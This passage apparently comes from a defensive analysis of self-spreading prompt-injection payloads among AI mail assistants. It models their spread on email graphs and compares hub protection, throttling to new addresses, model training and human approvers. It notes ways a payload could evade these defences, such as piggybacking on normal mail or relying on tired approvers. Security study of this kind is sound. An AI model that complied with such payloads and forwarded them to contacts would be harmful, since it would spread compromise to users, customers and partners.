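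Random gaps in a log lower most people's degrees by a similar proportion and leave the ranking roughly intact. A graph of internal mail, however, systematically omits outside contacts, so a sales representative with 10 colleagues and 2,000 customers would rank near the bottom. The operator can check for this by ranking accounts with and without outside recipients, since the organisation's own server records both. Accounts that rise sharply when outside recipients are included could spread a payload to customers and partners. The contacts of outside hubs remain unknown, so the best available defence against those hubs is to filter the mail they send in.

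### Limiting messages to new addresses

An attacker may also be able to change the graph. Balthrop and colleagues warn that if protecting hubs worked, virus writers could switch to another way of finding addresses. For example, a payload that makes assistants search the central directory would give every account nearly the same number of possible contacts, leaving no hubs to protect.

They recommend **throttling**, which limits how many new connections a computer can make in a given time. Their example is Nimda, a worm that tried to infect about 400 new web servers per second, while a normal computer contacts at most about one. A limit of one per second would slow the worm by a factor of 400, so an infection that would have spread in a day would take more than a year, and most legitimate traffic would be unaffected. Throttling works on any network, but it only delays the infection, and it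 is less effective if some computers have no limit.

For mail assistants, the limit would apply to addresses the account has not written to recently. Slowing the spread can stop an outbreak if staff clean up infected accounts in the meantime. Suppose an assistant can write to 10 such addresses a day, staff clean each account within a day, and each copy has an 8% chance of success (40% coverage and 20% compliance). An infected account then causes at most 0.8 new infections on average through these addresses, even if it has 1,000 contacts. If compliance were 60%, the limit would have to be four addresses a day to keep that average below one.

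Such a limit would rarely inconvenience ordinary users, since the Kiel students had only about 15 contacts each in 112 days. But the accounts with a good reason to exceed it, such as those that send announcements, are also the hubs. An operator can apply the limit to last month's log and see which accounts' messages it would have held back. If most of those accounts are hubs, exempting them would restore much of the danger, and it would be safer to have a person approve the held messages.

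A post to a list of 500 people must count as 500 addresses toward the limit, not one. Even then, the limit does not stop a payload that adds itself to mail the user is already sending, because that traffic looks normal.

### Protecting hubs or improving the model

Protecting hubs lowers the branching factor, while training the model to resist payloads lowers compliance in every account. The table compares the two approaches using the earlier example with a branching factor of 16, and gives the new infections per infected account for an ordinary payload and a strong one. Assistants cover 40% of hubs and 40% of other accounts. Hubs make up 5% of accounts but contribute 60% of the branching factor.

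| Measure | Payload succeeds 20% of the time | Payload succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 3.84 |
| Protect all hubs | 0.51 | 1.54 |
| Halve the success rate by training | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.77 |

Either measure is enough against the ordinary payload. Against the strong payload, neither is enough alone, but together they bring the number below one. Training alone would have to cut the success rate from 60% to below 16%.

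The measures combine well because their effects multiply. Protecting the hubs leaves 40% of the spread, and training halves that to 20%. Better training also means fewer accounts need protection. In the URV calculation, halving the pass-on probability from 20% to 10% reduces the share to protect from 15% of accounts to 5%. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham also found that their method still greatly reduced the share to protect when the infection often failed to spread.

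The two measures also tend to fail for different reasons. Training may still leave the model open to one strong payload that works in every account. An approver may notice that payload, but hubs send the most mail, so their approvers are the most likely to stop reading carefully. If approvers catch only 80% of the copies that hubs try to send, protecting hubs and halving the success rate leaves the strong payload at almost exactly one new infection per infected account. The operator could reduce the approvers' workload by having them check only messages to lists and to addresses the account has not written to recently, but copies sent to regular contacts would then go out unchecked.
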